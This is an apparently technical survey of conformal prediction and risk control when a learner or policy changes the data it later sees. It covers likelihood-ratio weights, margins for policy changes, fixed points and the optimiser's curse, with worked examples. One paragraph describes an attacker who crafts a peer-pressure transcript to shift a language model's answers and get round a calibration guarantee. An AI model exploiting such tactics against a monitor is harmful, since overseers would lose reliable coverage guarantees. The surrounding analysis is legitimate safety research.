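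An active learner or optimiser usually makes many choices, each based on all the earlier results. Prinster and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift. In 2024 they proved, much more generally, that valid conformal prediction sets exist for data with any joint probability density, no matter how the data points depend on one another.

Their argument extends the example of P and Q. Suppose we know the values of all the cases but not their order. Let f be the joint density, which gives the relative probability of each possible ordering. The share of case i is then

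p_i = (sum of f over the orderings that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

This is the conditional probability that the last case has the value i, and it requires no assumption about f. The new score therefore lies at or below the weighted 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. Treating the unknown new score as infinite never lowers the threshold, so the guarantee still holds. Exchangeability is the special case in which f is the same for every ordering and all the shares are equal.

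Tibshirani and colleagues came close to this result in 2019, but they assumed that f splits into a separate weight for each case and a factor that doesn't depend on the order. Prinster and colleagues showed that this assumption makes the shares easier to calculate but isn't needed for coverage.

The general theorem is hard to use because someone who wants a distribution-free method usually doesn't know f, and because the number of orderings is enormous. With 32 initial cases and five further queries, there are 37! orderings, or about 10^43.

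A fixed link between inputs and outcomes removes the first obstacle. In that case the joint density is a product of two parts,

f = (product of the probabilities of each input given all earlier cases) × (product of the probabilities of each outcome given its own input).

Reordering the cases doesn't change the second part, so it cancels when we divide one sum by the other. The first part contains only the distribution of the initial inputs and the rules by which the learner chose its queries. A learner that knows these can calculate the shares without knowing how outcomes arise. This is why we never needed the probability that P has a brightness of 3 in the example of P and Q.

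The number of orderings is still a problem, though a smaller one. The initial cases are independent draws from one distribution, so their order among themselves doesn't matter. If the learner's model also ignores the order of its training data, the computation for the fifth query is proportional to 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or about 52 million. By the tenth query it is about 5 × 10^15.

Prinster and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation that keeps only the factors for the d most recent choices. With d = 3, the work for the tenth query is proportional to 40 × 41 × 42, or 68,880. In their timing test, which started with 16 calibration cases, computing the weights took 0.0016 seconds at d = 3 and 14 seconds at d = 6. Each increase of d by one multiplied the time by more than ten.

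The theorem applies to the exact weights, not to this approximation. Barber and Tibshirani proved that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the true distribution of the data and the one that the weights assume. The distance between the true and approximate shares, averaged over datasets, is enough to bound this loss. In the example of P and Q, with a brightness of 1, using a share of 20% instead of 25% gives a distance of 0.05. But calculating this distance for a learner with many rounds would require the exact shares that the approximation was meant to avoid, so the case for a small d is experimental.

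The more recent *Conformal Policy Control* uses a different shortcut, treating the past cases as if a single mixture of all the past policies had produced them. Computation time then grows only in proportion to the number of cases, but the formal guarantee is again for exact weights. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that case-by-case ratios between old and new policies correct for the difference between the policies but do not explicitly account for how later cases depend on earlier ones.

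### The 2024 design and active learning experiments

Prinster and colleagues repeated the fluorescent protein task over several rounds, adding each new measurement to the data before the next choice. In one version they used ridge regression with 32 initial sequences and averaged the results over 1,000 random starts. Both the unweighted method and the one-step method of 2022 fell below the 90% coverage target, the one-step method in rounds two, three and four. Weights with d = 2 maintained the target coverage in all five rounds, for both blue and red fluorescence. Their intervals were wider than the one-step intervals in rounds two to four and about the same width in rounds one and five.

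A second version used a neural network, with 32 sequences for training and 32 for calibration, and ran for ten rounds with 500 random starts. Coverage again met its target in every round with d = 3 and d = 4, while the unweighted and one-step methods fell below it. The results for d = 3 and d = 4 were nearly identical, which suggests that the oldest choices contribute little here. But some of the intervals were infinite. The team suggested that the learner was choosing inputs too aggressively for its predictions to be reliably informative.

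The simpler methods tended to do worse when the initial data increased from 16 to 64 sequences for each purpose, so more data alone doesn't make it safe to ignore the shift. A likely reason is that a better model proposes more extreme sequences.

The active learning experiments ran longer, for 70 queries each. A Gaussian process model started with 64 training records and 16 calibration records, and its queries favoured inputs where its predictions were most uncertain. A coin flip assigned each new record to the training or calibration data. The team ran 350 random starts on each of four public datasets, which covered wing noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments. The unweighted and one-step methods lost coverage, as did adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its tolerance after each prediction according to whether the interval contained the true value. Weights with d = 3 kept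 coverage at or above 90% across all 70 queries on every dataset, and the intervals narrowed as data accumulated.

Infinite intervals appeared here too, which is unsurprising with 16 calibration cases. Capping the query probabilities, as described in the previous section, prevented them. The team set the cap before normalising the probabilities, and made it low enough that no possible query could have a one-step share of α or more. With the cap, the model's error fell more slowly at first on some datasets, but on most of those the final error was about the same as without it.

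These results support the approximation at a 90% coverage target, in simulations where the researchers wrote the query rule themselves. They are averages over hundreds of repetitions, so they don't show how coverage varies between learners. The simulations also didn't test the much smaller failure rates that a safety certificate might require.

### Knowing the query probabilities

The method requires the probability of each input, so the learner must choose inputs at random with known probabilities. In the experiments, the probability of each input was proportional to exp(λu), where u is the input's predicted brightness or the model's uncertainty about it.

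Many optimisers pick the option with the highest prediction. If an old case were swapped with the new one, such a learner would pick the old input with probability 1 or 0, and for most inputs the probability is 0. The new case then tends to hold all the weight, which makes its interval infinite. An engineer who wants useful intervals has to build some randomness into the choice.

If the probabilities are unknown, the engineer can estimate the likelihood ratios from samples of old and new inputs. *KMM-CP* (2026) does this with kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the average features of the calibration inputs match those of the new inputs.

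Errors in the estimated ratios can reduce coverage. For a fixed shift, Barber and Tibshirani show that the loss is at most half the average absolute difference between the true and estimated ratios, after the estimates are rescaled to average 1 on the calibration distribution. If an engineer expects the new policy to spend 40% of its time in region B and it actually spends 50%, this bound is 10 percentage points, so a nominal coverage of 90% guarantees only 80%.

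### Overlap between old and new inputs

If the old sampling could not have produced an input that the learner might now choose, the likelihood ratio for that input divides by zero.

This failure is easy to see when the probabilities are known. Prinster and colleagues show that if the initial distribution could not have produced the new input, their formula can give all the weight to the new case. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome. An engineer can use this as a signal to ask a human or collect more data.

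Estimated ratios can hide the problem. In the wing noise experiment, the random forest assigned probability 1 to an input being new in about 2% of cases, which implies an infinite ratio. To avoid numerical trouble, Tibshirani and colleagues limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no estimated odds could exceed 99 to 1. Average coverage was still good. But if an input has no counterpart in the old data, such a limit can produce a finite interval when the correct one is infinite.

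### A fixed link from inputs to outcomes

The cancellation that makes the weights computable requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same throughout. If a laboratory replaces its light detector halfway through a project, this assumption fails because the same protein now gives a different reading. The likelihood ratios account only for how the proteins were chosen, so they can't correct for the new detector.

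Whether the link between input and outcome is fixed can depend on what the input includes. If a forecaster predicts a pedestrian's path without data about the car, the link is not fixed, because the pedestrian reacts to the car. Adding the car's speed to the input may make the link stable. A change in speed is then a shift in inputs, which reweighting can correct for if the old and new speeds overlap.

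*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a case where enlarging the input doesn't help. A language model receives the same questions as during calibration, but it now also sees a transcript from its peers that puts pressure on its answers. If the input is just the question, every likelihood ratio equals 1 and weighting changes nothing. If the input also includes the transcript, the input distribution changes, but an attacker chooses the transcript and can change it after seeing the defender's estimate. The defender therefore has no fixed new distribution from which to calculate a ratio.

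Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers one prediction at a time. At 90% coverage, a learner that makes 70 queries could miss up to seven times on average. Using the union bound to limit the chance of any miss to 10% would require α = 0.1/70 for each query. Even with equal weights, a finite interval would then require at least 699 calibration cases. The guarantee also assumes that the rule for choosing inputs doesn't depend on the prediction sets themselves. An engineer who compares the sets for several values of λ before picking one makes the rule depend on those sets, and the coverage guarantee then no longer applies, according to *Conformal Policy Control*.

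## Carrying a bound from one policy to the next

Likelihood-ratio weights can't carry a bound from one fixed route to another, and they become too uneven to use over a long drive, even when the policies are randomised. Engineers then have to connect the old and new policies in some other way, or use a method that doesn't need a connection.

### Fresh runs of a frozen policy

The most direct approach is to stop changing the policy, run it n times and count the failures. Each run gives one independent outcome, safe or unsafe, even if the car reaches strange states or pedestrians react to it. If all n runs are safe, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 safe runs in a row, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

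The remaining assumption is that the starting situation of each run, including the people in it, comes from the distribution that the car will meet in service. This assumption would fail if pedestrians grew used to the car over several months.

Engineers can also measure errors instead of counting failures. Suppose a controller leaves room for prediction errors up to r. If the engineers run that exact controller and the conformal threshold for its errors is no higher than r, the controller passes. If the threshold is much lower than r, they may want to redesign the controller using the smaller value, but the redesigned controller is a new, untested policy.

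*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an extreme example of what can go wrong when a bound is carried over to a new policy. A system has one coordinate x, which must not fall below zero. The engineers' model says that a positive input raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. During calibration, a constant input of −0.3 pushes x upwards, so every run is safe, and the model's error in the rate of change of x stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs. The engineers then build a controller that tolerates errors up to 1.34. Because it relies on the model for the direction of the effect, it applies a positive input of at least 0.84, which drives x below zero in every run. The system has not changed, but the model's error grows with the size of the input, and the new controller uses larger inputs.

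The main drawback of fresh runs is that someone must operate the policy before it has a certificate. A simulator removes the danger, but the certificate then applies only to the simulated world. Any later change to the policy, even a retuned setting, means starting the count of runs again from zero.

### Calibrating on whole environments

Another simple repair is to treat a whole environment as one case. Suppose a robot moves through buildings and uses a learned detector to locate furniture. The engineers score each building, rather than each camera view, by the largest error the detector makes at any position the robot could occupy. They compute the conformal threshold q from n buildings. In a new building, the detector's error is at most q everywhere, with probability at least 1−α.

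This statement holds for any policy, even if the engineers change the policy after seeing q, because every route the robot can take stays within the positions that the score already covers. It requires the buildings to be exchangeable, but not the views within them.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues developed safety assurances of this kind for robots that navigate with learned perception. Binny and Dixit point out that the guarantee covers only static environments without other agents and requires a sampling-based planner. The maximum remains computable if the planner moves only between a finite set of sampled positions.

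Calibrating on whole buildings requires a larger threshold and leaves fewer data points. Suppose the detector makes a serious error at one viewpoint in 1,000, independently, and each building has 500 viewpoints. About 39% of buildings will contain at least one serious error, so a threshold that covers 99.9% of views covers every view in only 61% of buildings. Each building counts as one calibration case, however many images it supplies. For α = 0.01, a finite threshold requires at least 99 buildings.

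The same idea would work for pedestrians if engineers could record how each person would respond to every policy the car might follow, but they can observe only one response per encounter. The next method replaces the missing observations with an assumption about how much the responses can differ.

### A margin for the change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues build on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for data that someone may perturb by a limited amount. Suppose a perturbation can raise a nonconformity score by at most M. If the original score is at most q with probability 1−α, then the perturbed score is at most q + M with at least the same probability. This holds even if the person choosing the perturbation has seen the calibration data.

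For a planner, the perturbation is the change of policy. The same pedestrian, with the same intentions, could meet the car under the old plan or the new one. The team assumes that the pedestrian's position differs between these two cases by at most β times the largest difference in the car's controls at any step. The forecast stays the same, so the score, which is the largest forecast error, also changes by at most this amount.

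The method works in episodes:

1. Run the current policy n times and compute the threshold q from the recorded errors.
2. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q plus β times the change in the policy.
3. Plan a route that is safe for every path within r′ of the forecast, deploy it and repeat.

The first episode needs a radius the engineers already know is safe. They might choose one large enough to be valid for any policy the car could follow.

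The threshold in step 1 uses Vovk's two-parameter guarantee, with confidence 1−δ. The team subtracts the correction term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), from α in advance. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n must be at least 150 for the adjusted α to be positive. With 200 runs, q is the third-largest recorded error.

### Solving for the new radius

Step 2 is circular because the change in the policy depends on the new radius. One solution is to try different radii, plan a route for each, and take the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. This can be slow, since each one requires solving the planning problem again.

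A faster solution assumes that the planner's controls change by at most L for each unit of change in the radius. Let κ = βL, a number that the team calls the closed-loop gain. It limits how much the pedestrian's errors can grow for each unit by which the radius changes. It is then enough to find the smallest r′ with

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the old radius. If q is at most r, the radius will shrink, so |r′ − r| equals r − r′. Collecting the terms in r′ gives

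r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

For κ = 0.2, an old radius of 2 metres and a measured threshold of 1 metre, the new radius is (1 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1.17 metres. As a check, the radius moves by 0.83 metres, so errors may grow by 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 metres, and 1 + 0.17 = 1.17.

If q is greater than r, the radius must grow, and the solution is

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

If the old radius is the same, a measured threshold of 3 metres gives a new radius of 2.6/0.8 = 3.25 metres. The new radius has to be larger than the measured threshold because enlarging the radius also changes the policy.

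The second formula shows why κ must be below 1. Each extra metre of radius can add κ metres to the pedestrian's errors. If κ is 1 or more, the requirement grows at least as fast as the radius, so a radius that starts too small stays too small. This problem arises only when the radius must grow, because the shrinking formula satisfies the inequality for any κ.

The assumption about the planner can fail even when people behave smoothly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L for planning problems that are convex and have a single, well-behaved optimum. If a car passes in front of a pedestrian at one radius but behind at a slightly larger one, its plan makes a jump that no finite L can bound. The slower search doesn't need L, but in such cases it may find no radius that works.

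### When the radius settles

Each episode has its own safety guarantee even if the radius never settles, but engineers would also like to know that repeated updates bring it to a useful value. The natural target is a radius r* equal to the true 1−α quantile of the errors under the policy it produces. This radius is valid once deployed and no larger than necessary.

The convergence proof follows the distance between the current radius and r*. This distance affects the next radius twice. The true quantile can differ from r* by up to κ times the distance, and the safety margin can add another κ times the distance. Ignoring measurement error, the next distance is therefore at most

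- 2κ/(1 + κ) times the current one if the radius shrinks,
- 2κ/(1 − κ) times the current one if the radius grows.

The proof uses the larger factor for both cases, which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. For κ = 0.2 the factor is 0.5, so the bound on the distance halves in each episode. For κ = 0.6 it is 3, so the bound triples in each episode and becomes useless. Measurement error also matters more as κ approaches 1/3. If each measured threshold is off by at most C, the radius eventually comes within C/(1 − 3κ) of the target, which is 2.5C for κ = 0.2 and 10C for κ = 0.3.

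The limit of 1/3 is sufficient for convergence but seems stricter than necessary. If every threshold were measured exactly and κ were below 1, the formulas imply that a radius above r* would shrink towards r* without passing it, and a radius below r* would rise to r* or beyond in one step. After that the radius could only shrink, and the shrinking factor would be below 1.

The chances of failure also add up across episodes. If each of 20 episodes has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the union bound on the chance of at least one unlucky set is 100%, which gives no guarantee for the 20 episodes together. A team that wants all 20 guarantees to hold at once with 95% confidence can use δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 in each episode, which requires larger thresholds or more runs.

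### The car and the drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with a 90% target. In the first, a car must stay at least 0.8 distance units from a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The predictor omits this reaction by design. Each episode provided 1,000 runs.

With the margin, the radius fell from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, the car's route improved, and coverage stayed at the target. Naive recalibration uses each measured threshold as the next radius, without a margin. Its tubes around the forecast contained the pedestrian's path in almost none of the early runs, though coverage recovered once the radius stabilised. Two other rules calibrated only once and kept a radius of about 0.54. They gave better routes, but their coverage also fell almost to zero.

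Naive recalibration fails early because it sets its threshold from data collected while the car keeps far away, when the pedestrian hardly reacts and the predictor's errors are small. The resulting small threshold lets the car come much closer, which provokes the reaction that the predictor does not model. A pedestrian can leave the tube without being hit, though, and one who leaves it by backing away from the car is in less danger than the forecast suggests.

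In the second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and the radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes. For the first update, the measured threshold was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the formula gave a new radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

But no collisions occurred under any rule in the comparison, even those without a margin. According to the team, the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training with similar drones, so a new policy changed their behaviour little. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can remove excess caution, but not that it prevents accidents. The gain of 0.6 is well above 1/3, so the convergence theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled.

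The drone certificate also lacks a joint guarantee for the five other drones. The team computed a threshold for each one and used the largest. This gives 90% coverage for each drone separately, but the union bound allows a 50% chance that at least one leaves its tube. Scoring each run by its largest error over all five drones would have given a joint guarantee.

### Bounds that survive their own deployment

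The target radius r* is a fixed point because deploying it produces data that lead back to the same radius. Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea to prominence in machine learning in 2020 with performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In the summary in *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model would have a lower expected loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

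A stable model can differ from an optimal one. A bank's lending rule may be the best response to its current applicants, even though another rule would have attracted applicants who are easier to assess. Neither stability nor optimality limits harm, since a stable model can still have a high loss.

The simplest way to look for a fixed point is to deploy, recalibrate and repeat. Suppose a car that leaves less room provokes larger reactions, so that 90% of a forecaster's errors are below 1.2 − 0.2r when the car plans with radius r. At r = 2, the measured threshold is 0.8. Deploying 0.8 raises the required radius to 1.04, deploying 1.04 lowers it to 0.992, and the sequence quickly approaches 1. However, the radii of 0.8 and 0.992 were too small while in use. The margin rule with κ = 0.2 would have moved from 2 straight to (0.8 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1, which is valid immediately.

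Binny and Dixit use a smoothed form of this repetition, which they call iterative conformal prediction. After each batch of runs, the safety margin moves 80% or 90% of the way to the newly measured threshold. Their convergence proof uses two sensitivity constants, which limit how much the threshold changes when the distribution of encounters changes and how much the distribution changes when the threshold does. If the product of these constants is below 1, each round brings any two starting distributions closer together, so the process has exactly one fixed point and converges to it.

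The safety guarantee applies only once the process reaches the fixed point, and the process starts with no margin for prediction errors. In the two-vehicle simulation, driving without a margin led to a collision in 43% of runs, so the process should be run in a simulator.

Their tests gave each method the same total number of calibration runs. A run succeeded if the controlled vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided.

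| Method | Success, two vehicles | Success, three vehicles | Errors beyond the margin, two vehicles (limit 15%) | Errors beyond the margin, three vehicles (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | 24.5% | – | – |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 88.5% | 0.3% | 40.4% |
| Iterative | 96.5% | 87.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Iterative, with the predictor retrained | 97.0% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 7.1% |

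The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6% is a relative gain, from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. Achieving this gain required both retraining and recalibrating the predictor in each round. With three vehicles, recalibration alone had a slightly lower success rate than a single calibration, though it greatly reduced the share of errors that exceeded the margin.

With two vehicles, the single calibration produced margins that were too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, the margins were far too small. Engineers therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions will always make the margins too small or always make them too large.

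With three vehicles and no retraining, the procedure stopped after four rounds because the margins had almost stopped changing. When the researchers continued it, the margins began to move again, so they concluded that this fixed point was unstable. A small change between rounds is therefore weak evidence that a policy has reached a lasting balance with its surroundings.

### Limiting average harm along the way

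Li and colleagues combine the fixed-point setting with a guarantee for every step. A single number λ controls how cautious a decision rule is. For a bank, a lower λ means more automatic loan approvals. The process starts at a value so cautious that the loss is zero, then lowers λ in stages. A candidate λ is acceptable if

measured loss at λ + confidence width + τ × (current λ − candidate λ) ≤ α.

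The bank measures the loss by applying the candidate rule to applicants who responded to the current rule. The confidence width accounts for sampling error, and the last term accounts for applicants changing their behaviour in response to the new rule. With α = 0.30, a confidence width of 0.04 and τ = 1.4, the bank may move from λ = 1 to 0.9 only if the measured loss at 0.9 is at most 0.30 − 0.04 − 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.12.

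The theorem requires τ to be at least γ, the true sensitivity of the losses to λ. The Wasserstein distance measures this sensitivity. It is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, and the average loss can change by no more than this distance. If τ meets the requirement, then with probability 1−δ every deployed rule has an expected loss of at most α, and the final rule's expected loss is within a chosen tolerance of α. Unlike the margin method's per-episode guarantee, this one covers the whole sequence of rules together.

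They tested the procedure on credit data, with simulated applicants who lowered their predicted default risk by up to 0.3 whenever this was enough for automatic approval. The loss was the share of applicants who gained approval and then seriously fell behind on payments. They found that γ was at most 1.38 in this simulation. With τ at or above γ, the procedure achieved the intended risk control but took smaller steps and needed more rounds. The final loss also stayed within the limit for some values of τ that were too low for the theorem, including 0.5 and 1.0. They calculated the confidence width using the central limit theorem, so in this experiment it was approximate even for large τ.

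An extension limits the average of the worst 10% of losses, which a user may care about more than the overall average. This requires τ to be ten times as large relative to γ. Most borrowers in that test caused no loss, so the team used 10,000 applicants per round to measure the losses from the few who did.

### Feedback controllers and teams of robots

The theory behind the car simulation covers plans that fix every control in advance, but most real controllers respond to what happens. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* extends the margin method to these controllers. The score is the largest error in a model of the system's own motion. The paper measures a change of policy by the largest difference between the old and new controllers' outputs at any state in a bounded region. As in imitation learning, the effects of a small difference can compound over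 time.

The clearest test used a point moving through a maze of 17 circular obstacles, with κ = 0.3. The margin settled within about two episodes. In the final comparison, the model's errors stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for naive recalibration and 66.8% for a single calibration. The target was 90%, so the new method was valid but more cautious than necessary. All three methods again avoided collisions. A single calibration also worked well in a pendulum test that earlier researchers had designed to demonstrate it.

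Teams of robots pose a further problem because one robot's errors depend on another's. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a whole mission as one calibration case. Suppose five robots track a target and the user requires at least four of them to stay within their error limit. The mission's score is then the fourth-smallest of the five robots' errors. Only the missions need to be independent, so the robots may influence each other in any way during a mission. The drawback is that 500 missions provide only 500 scores, however many robots take part.

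They also replace the simple confidence correction with an exact binomial calculation, which reduces the minimum number of runs from 150 to 29 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The robots calculate the thresholds by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and stopping early can only make the result more cautious. If no new set of margins satisfies the inequalities, the team returns to its starting margins, which must already be safe.

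In one simulation, six drones of two types lifted a load together. The errors were the differences between commanded and actual lifting forces. After five rounds, the margin for the light drones had fallen from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, but the margin for the heavy ones had hardly changed, ending at 1.48. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The average maximum position error was 7.7 centimetres with the margins, down from 10.5 without them.

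### Where the sensitivity constants come from

Every method that certifies a policy before running it needs a limit on how strongly the world responds. For the lifting task, Cherenson and Panagou derived that limit from the equations of motion, the control algorithm and known bounds on the drones' physical parameters. The resulting limits on sensitivity were 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They then simulated the same missions under different margins, and every observed sensitivity stayed below these limits. The limit is well supported here because the engineers built the whole system and knew its equations.

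Nobody has such equations for pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how to calculate β if one knows how much each next position depends on the current positions and controls, but the limit grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose moving the car by 1 metre can shift the pedestrian's next position by 5 centimetres, and any existing difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 5% per step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second then requires a margin of 0.63 metres for a one-second plan and 52 metres for a five-second plan. The 52-metre margin is valid but much too large, since no pedestrian could run that far in five seconds.

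The team suggests estimating the constants instead, by running the planner with a range of radii and recording the steepest changes in the controls and in the other agents' paths. Under additional assumptions about the data, this gives an upper limit that holds with confidence 1−δ_β. The confidence in the safety guarantee then falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β, for example from 95% to 90% if δ and δ_β are both 0.05.

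That small reduction depends on the estimate being an upper limit. The steepest change in a sample can't exceed the steepest possible change, and it may be much smaller if people react sharply only in situations that the sample missed. In the earlier example, κ = 0.2 gave a new radius of 1.17 metres. If the true gain is 0.4, the errors may need a radius of 1.33 metres, and the theorem no longer guarantees any coverage at 1.17 metres.

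To collect the estimates, the engineers must try a range of radii, including small ones, which means running aggressive policies before they have a certificate for them. Measuring β directly also means comparing the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two policies. This can be done in a simulator, by repeating an encounter with the same random numbers, but not on a real street. Li and colleagues only need to compare the distributions of losses under different rules, which can come from separate groups of people. They still advise choosing τ from knowledge of the problem, because γ is typically unknown.

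Comparing distributions also helps when people make abrupt decisions. A pedestrian may wait at one car speed and cross at a slightly higher one, ending up several metres from where they would have waited. An arbitrarily small change in the car's speed can therefore produce a large change in the pedestrian's path, so no finite β bounds each person's response. But if speeding up by 0.1 metres per second changes the decision of only 1% of pedestrians, the average of a loss between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01, and a limit on average harm can allow for that shift.

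## Choosing a policy with the same data that certifies it

When engineers use the same tests to choose among several policies and to certify the one they choose, an unsafe policy can look safe. Suppose a company has 20 policies for a delivery robot. Each brings the robot too close to a pedestrian on 12% of trips, and the company tolerates 10%. It tests each policy on 100 independent trips and accepts any policy with at most 10 violations. Each policy has a 0.33 probability of passing by luck. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.67^20, or about 0.0003, so the company will almost certainly find a policy that looks safe. The lowest count among the 20 is about six violations on average, a rate of 6%, which is half the true rate.

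Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It would also mislead the hospital that adopted the dosing rule with the lowest bound.

### Fresh data, stricter tests and reweighted records

The simplest remedy is to pick a policy using one set of trips and test only that policy on another. The choice then can't bias the test, but chance still affects it, and a policy with a 12% violation rate would again pass a third of the time. If policies with violation rates above 10% are to have less than a 5% chance of passing, the company must allow at most four violations in 100 trips. A good policy with a true rate of 5% then passes only 44% of the time. If that policy fails, the company needs fresh trips for the next test, because trying the other candidates on the same trips would bring back the selection problem.

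Another remedy is to test every candidate on the same data by a stricter standard. If the company divides its 5% risk of error equally among the 20 policies, each test may have at most a 0.25% chance of accepting an unsafe policy, so a policy passes only if it has at most two violations. The company can then choose freely among the policies that pass. But a policy with a 5% violation rate now passes only 12% of the time.

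Learn Then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, generalises this approach. For each setting of a system, it tests the hypothesis that the expected loss is above α, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps the settings where it rejects that hypothesis. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, states the framework's guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the chosen setting has an expected loss of at most α.

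These tests require data from each candidate. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a candidate's loss from the records of an older policy, using the identity

average loss under the new policy = average of (likelihood ratio × loss) under the old policy.

Suppose the robot can pass a pedestrian slowly or quickly, and the old policy chose the quick pass 10% of the time. Its records contain 900 slow passes with nine violations and 100 quick passes with 16. A new policy would pass quickly half the time, so each slow pass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each quick pass a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The new policy's estimated violation rate is (9 × 0.56 + 16 × 5)/1,000 = 8.5%.

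Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, turns the estimate into a bound by adding a margin proportional to the largest weight. For 1,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin would be 3.9 percentage points if the robot had run the new policy itself. With a largest weight of 5, it is 19 points, so the upper limit on the violation rate is 28%. Sharper inequalities reduce the margin, but large weights still widen it.

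Philip Thomas and colleagues used such inequalities for high-confidence policy improvement in 2015 and extended the idea to Seldonian algorithms in 2019. The user states a constraint directly, such as at most a 5% probability of harm, and the algorithm returns a policy only if the data provide enough evidence that it meets the constraint. The user therefore doesn't have to guess which training penalty will produce an acceptable failure rate. The drawback is that the algorithm may return nothing. *Conformal Policy Control* also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't make someone else's unsafe policy safe enough to deploy.

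### Conformal risk control

Learn Then Test and Seldonian algorithms limit the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to an unsafe choice. A user who only needs to limit the average loss over calibration sets can usually choose less cautious settings. Conformal risk control provides such a limit for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, such as missed outcomes.

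Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, which can be at most B. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the new case, whose loss nobody knows yet. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which a miss has a loss of 1. For the hospital with 99 patients and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine misses, which again makes the threshold the 90th smallest error.

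The proof compares this choice with the one we would make if we knew the new case's loss, which is the smallest λ for which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of these, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The actual rule counts the unknown loss as B, so it never chooses a smaller λ. If a larger λ can never increase the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is no higher.

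This last step needs a monotone loss, one that never rises as λ increases. Some useful losses are not monotone. Suppose a program deletes claims from a medical answer if their confidence scores are below a threshold, and the loss is the fraction of remaining claims that are false. An answer contains four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first is false. If the program keeps all four claims, the loss is 25%. A more cautious threshold of 0.85 leaves only the false claim, so the loss rises to 100%.

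The rule can then fail badly, as the delivery robot example shows. Suppose the company adds a fallback policy that never causes violations and ranks it as the most cautious. With B = 1 and 100 trips, conformal risk control accepts a policy if it causes at most nine violations, and each of the 20 unsafe policies passes with probability 0.23. The rule tries policies from boldest to most cautious and stops at the first that passes, so it reaches the fallback only 0.6% of the time. The average violation rate is 11.9%, compared with 12% if the company chose at random among the unsafe policies.

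### Stability or a finite grid

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an example with the same structure and shows that enough data can make the rule safe again. For the robot, about 450 trips per policy would reduce the average violation rate to 10%, because the unsafe policies would then fail often enough for the company to use the fallback.

Their general result applies when the user chooses among m settings. For independent cases, the expected loss is at most α plus

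D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

To guarantee an expected loss of at most α, the user can run the rule with a tolerance of α − D, if the most cautious setting has an expected loss below that. With 100 settings and 10,000 calibration cases, D is 0.018, so a tolerance of 0.082 guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.10. Doubling the number of settings raises D only to 0.019. But for the robot's 21 policies and 100 trips, D is about 0.15, more than the whole tolerance. Aldirawi and colleagues also proved that conformal risk control can exceed its tolerance by an amount proportional to √(ln(m)/n), so a correction of this size is unavoidable without further assumptions.

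In a test on an object detector with a tolerance of 0.33, the measured loss exceeded the tolerance in about 48% of 3,000 random data splits without the correction and about 1% with it. The uncorrected rule limits only the average loss, which was close to 0.33, so exceeding the tolerance in about half the splits was not really a failure. The corrected rule was more cautious and produced larger prediction sets, with 8.7 objects on average instead of 5.1. Its formal guarantee also required a loss below about 0.29 at the most cautious setting, but the measured loss there was about 0.32.

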